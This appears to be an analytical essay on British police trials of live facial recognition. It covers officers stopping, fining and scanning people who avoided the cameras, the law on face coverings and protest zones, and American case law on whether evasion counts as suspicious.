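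At Romford in early 2019, the briefings no longer mentioned intention, and officers could check the identity of anyone whose avoidance they considered suspicious. On the first day they arrested four people who had avoided the cameras, although Romford was much quieter than Leicester Square had been just before Christmas. Fussey and Murray think this strongly suggests that officers used their discretion inconsistently. The looser instructions and the handheld devices, which had mostly failed or gone unused in Soho, may also have contributed.

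### The Romford arrests

Police made eight arrests during the first Romford deployment, on 31 January 2019, but only two followed alerts from the cameras on the van. The other six happened as follows:

| What happened first | What officers did | Reason for arrest |
|---|---|---|
| One person used a hood to hide their face while passing the cameras | Scanned the person's face with a handheld device, which found a match on the watchlist | Wanted for a serious offence |
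| Two people passed the information boards and ran down a side street | Chased, stopped and searched them | Drug offences |
| One person avoided the van | Searched the person | Drug offences |
| Security guards in a nearby shopping centre caught two suspected shoplifters | Scanned their faces; neither was on the watchlist | Suspected shoplifting |

The suspected shoplifters had not avoided the cameras. The other four arrests don't show whether avoidance is a useful clue, because Fussey and Murray don't say how many avoiders officers stopped without finding anything. The drug arrests also raise a legal question, because finding drugs cannot justify a search after the fact. Fussey and Murray do not record what grounds the officers had beyond the avoidance.

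The deployment ended early, at about 4:30 pm, because so many officers were busy arresting people who had refused to walk past the cameras. That left too few officers to test live facial recognition or look for people on a watchlist, the two things the police had come to do.

### The £90 fine

The best-known stop of someone avoiding the cameras took place the same day. A man covered the lower part of his face as he walked past them, and officers stopped him and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

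Carlo told the researchers that police fined the man for having a scarf over his mouth and chin, and goaded him. She said he had apparently sworn, though she did not hear it. Biometric Update's *Covering your face to avoid facial recognition could result in fines*, relaying a report in The Independent, adds that he showed identification when officers asked and that, according to Carlo, they then became "accusatory and aggressive". The Independent's story does not separately support her account, because Fussey and Murray found that it repeated the campaigners' tweets almost word for word.

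A Met spokesperson said officers stopped the man because they believed he was acting suspiciously, and that he then "became aggressive and made threats towards officers", according to *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial*, an article by the policing journalist Thompson (2019). A crew from the BBC technology programme *Click* filmed the incident, and the BBC broadcast it that May.

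One of the researchers watched independent media footage of a confrontation that escalated. Without saying who was to blame, Fussey and Murray ask how far the trial itself created the conflict, and whether officers should have considered that before issuing a fine.

Officially, then, police penalised the man for his conduct during the stop, not for covering his face. But the confrontation happened only because they stopped him, and the only reason they gave for the stop was suspicious behaviour. A scarf over the mouth is weak grounds for suspicion on the coldest day of the winter, although Biometric Update reports that he also had his head down. According to the same article, a sign at the deployment stated that anyone who declined a scan would "not necessarily be viewed as suspicious", which left officers free to treat a refusal as suspicious.

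### Scanning people who avoided the camera

The footage also showed an officer using a handheld device early in the encounter to photograph the man, who had tried to avoid a facial recognition camera. The officer mentioned that he was taking a picture as he pressed the shutter, and the man gave no sign of agreeing. The device used facial recognition to compare his face with the watchlist and found no match.

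If police have only a fixed camera, someone who turns back keeps their face out of the system, even if officers then ask for a name. But officers with a handheld device can stop the person for avoiding the camera and scan them anyway. The officer who found the avoidance suspicious may also judge the match.

More officers can now use facial recognition on their phones. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports that Merseyside Police put the technology on 125 officers' phones in a pilot area, and that officers in South Wales and Gwent also have it. The Met set aside about £763,000 for its six-month trial of handheld facial recognition, according to *Met Police trialling use of handheld facial recognition technology, mayor confirms* (Hackney Citizen, 2026).

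Officers typically use these apps when someone refuses to say who they are or seems to have given a false name. That could include someone who avoids the fixed cameras and lawfully withholds their name. Merseyside Police say their officers scan people only for a legitimate policing purpose and after trying all other reasonable ways to identify them. The question is again whether avoiding a camera gives officers such a purpose.

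The standard could be looser at protests. When members of an ethics committee asked West Midlands Police how much evidence officers would need to use handheld facial recognition there, an officer mentioned a policing purpose and "a reasonable belief that the group will cause disruption". Because that test concerns the group, officers could use the technology on someone in it who had given no cause for suspicion.

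### Signs and ways round

Fussey and Murray argue that consent is meaningful only if people know what they are agreeing to, have a real alternative, and can choose it without a penalty. The trials often did not meet even the first condition. On the first morning in Soho, at Cambridge Circus, the van was unmarked and people reached the signs only after passing through the cameras' field of view. At the other deployments, the signs stood outside the field of view, but people walked into it within a few seconds of reaching them.

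The routes around the cameras also varied. At Romford, people could avoid the cameras by crossing the street. At Stratford, they had to walk for an extra 18 minutes or pay to go through the Underground station. The signs and leaflets did not show the cameras' range, so people trying to avoid them could not be sure they had.

National guidance now treats avoidance as a right. *Where*, the College of Policing's guidance on the time and place of deployments, says signs should give people enough time to "exercise their right not to walk into the zone of recognition". Surrey Police's *Policy Document for the Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition (LFR) Technology* (2025), which also covers Sussex, says signs will be placed across a wider area than the zone so that people can choose not to enter.

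British Transport Police go further by requiring commanders to tell officers that they have no power to make anyone cooperate in having their image captured, and that reasonable routes around the zone are available. However, the force's policy is to put notices "immediately before" the area, which may leave people little time to turn off in a crowded station. The force also recognises that blind passengers may need an announcement, but it decides with each station's operator whether to make one, because a station-wide message could suggest that the cameras cover the whole building.

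Facial recognition may become harder to avoid in central London once the Met installs its planned lamp-post cameras. Computer Weekly reports that the force can move them to "target emerging hotspots", so a route without cameras one week may have them the next.

### What officers may ask and what they may demand

Big Brother Watch's *A guide to facial recognition at protests* says people may cover their faces and avoid the camera zone, and that police may ask why but cannot make them walk through it. This is consistent with the College of Policing's guidance and the ordinary law on police questions.

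The principle is older than live facial recognition. A Metropolitan Police draft procedure on filming (2005) warned officers that there was "no power to stop a person merely to record their image". In 2013 the High Court considered a protest where police had surrounded a crowd and refused to let people leave until they gave their details and stood in front of a camera. It held that officers could not lawfully make this a condition of leaving.

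Current police instructions make clear that nobody has to be scanned, but they do not specify whether taking another route to avoid the cameras can count against someone. An officer could accept that a woman was entitled to cross the road and still claim that doing so was suspicious.

### Powers over face coverings

Covering one's face in the street is not generally an offence in England and Wales. But under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a uniformed officer can order someone to remove an item that the officer reasonably believes they are wearing wholly or mainly to conceal their identity. The power applies only in an area and for a period that a senior officer has authorised. An inspector can authorise it for up to 24 hours if they reasonably believe that activities in the area are likely to involve offences. Refusing to remove the item can lead to a month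 in prison.

The officer does not have to suspect the wearer of a crime. The power could apply to someone who covers their face only to avoid facial recognition, because they are still concealing their identity, but someone wearing a scarf because of the cold should be able to keep it on. Code A, the Home Office's guidance on searches, says that a covering worn for religious reasons does not meet the test just because it hides the face. The power applies only to the covering, so an officer cannot use it to send the person past a camera.

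Under the 1994 Act, a person commits an offence only by disobeying an officer's order, but the Crime and Policing Act 2026 goes further at protests. Sections 157 to 159 let an officer of at least inspector rank designate, for up to 24 hours, an area where a protest is happening or may happen. Concealing one's identity there can be an offence even without an order. Liberty calls these areas "mask-free zones". Byline Times (2026) reports that the offence came into force on 29 June 2026.

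The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says some protesters cover their faces to avoid criminal liability. Others may do it to stay out of a facial recognition system. The bill as introduced had defences for coverings worn for health, religion or work, but none for privacy.

The Met first used live facial recognition at a protest in May 2026, during an anti-immigration march in central London, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The offence had not yet taken effect. If police now put cameras inside a designated area, protesters there could not lawfully hide their faces for privacy, and might be able to avoid a scan only by staying away from that part of the protest. No force appears to have announced that it has used the cameras in a designated area.

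### American cases on evasion

American courts have often had to decide whether avoiding the police is suspicious. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), a man ran when he saw police cars arrive in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that officers had enough suspicion to stop him, relying on both the area and his "unprovoked flight". The court distinguished running away from refusing to cooperate. In *Florida v. Royer* (1983), it had said that a person may decline to listen to an officer's questions and walk on, and that this does not by itself justify detention.

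By that reasoning, the two people who ran down a side street at Romford gave officers more cause for suspicion than a man who covered his chin. But they had passed a sign about cameras before they ran, and under *Wardlow* running is not sufficient cause for suspicion in every location.

Drivers who turn away from police checkpoints are a closer comparison, and state courts disagree about whether police can stop them. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Scavello* (1999) that a legal U-turn was not enough to justify a stop. North Carolina's highest court held in *State v. Foreman* (2000) that officers could stop a driver who turned off just before a drink-driving checkpoint, even if the turn was legal.

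Police in Missouri put up motorway signs warning of a drug checkpoint ahead, but placed the checkpoint at an exit before the advertised location to catch drivers who turned off. In *United States v. Yousif* (2002), a federal appeals court held that taking the exit after seeing the signs did not by itself justify a stop, since innocent drivers might do the same. The argument applies even more strongly to facial recognition, because pedestrians in Britain never have to walk past the camera, whereas drivers who reach a lawful checkpoint have to stop.

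### How suspicious is avoidance?

People on a watchlist have the best reason to avoid the cameras, and some probably do. Officers at the second Stratford deployment blamed publicity for the lack of alerts, saying that the whole neighbourhood knew about the cameras by the afternoon. If officers had to ignore avoidance completely, any wanted person who saw a sign could safely turn away. At Romford, one person who hid their face turned out to be wanted for a serious offence.

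But wanted people are rare. In 2026 the Met's cameras have given an alert for about one face in 1,600, and nearly all those alerts were correct by the force's own count. Suppose that one passer-by in 1,600 is on the watchlist, that everyone on it avoids the cameras, and that one in 100 other people does too. If officers stopped everyone who avoided the cameras, about 94 per cent of the people they stopped would not be on the watchlist.

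Running away could be much stronger evidence that someone is on the watchlist than raising a collar. If one in ten people on the watchlist ran when they saw the sign, but only one in 10,000 others did, 38 per cent of the runners would be on the list. All these rates of avoidance are invented, and the true number of wanted people may be higher because the cameras miss some. Still, the calculation shows why an instruction to look for "avoidance" is too broad, because it covers both sprinting down a side street and raising a collar.

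People who are not wanted also have reasons to avoid the cameras, and the police have helped to create those reasons. Shaun Thompson, whom officers stopped because he looks like his brother, would be sensible to take another street. In *Commonwealth v. Warren* (2016), the highest court in Massachusetts similarly said that Black men in Boston might run from police to avoid yet another stop, not because they were guilty.

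Guidance describes staying out of the zone as a right. If using that right can lead to questions, a search or a scan on an officer's phone, a cautious person may decide that walking past the camera is less trouble. The sign would then put pressure on people to be scanned. The police could answer that they do not rely on consent, so the signs are there only to inform people. That may be right in law, but it does not fit the guidance.

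A workable rule would be that taking another route or covering one's face is never enough to justify a detention or search, though officers could consider it alongside other evidence, such as a resemblance to someone they know is wanted. Some wanted people would still get away, but a force that announces its cameras has already accepted that risk.

### No figures on avoidance stops

It is unknown whether officers still stop people for avoiding the cameras, or how often. Big Brother Watch's *Can we take your details* claims that police are "grabbing" people who cover their faces and demanding their details, but gives no dates, places or numbers. The Romford cases, from early 2019, remain the best documented.

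Police records focus on alerts. British Transport Police's register covers true and false alerts, the apparent age, sex and race of the people involved, and what happened when officers spoke to them, but it has no entry for people stopped after avoiding the cameras. The Met's public log does not count people stopped for this reason either. If officers search someone, the search should appear in the force's stop and search data, but the national figures have no category for camera avoidance. A conversation that ends without a search may leave no public record.
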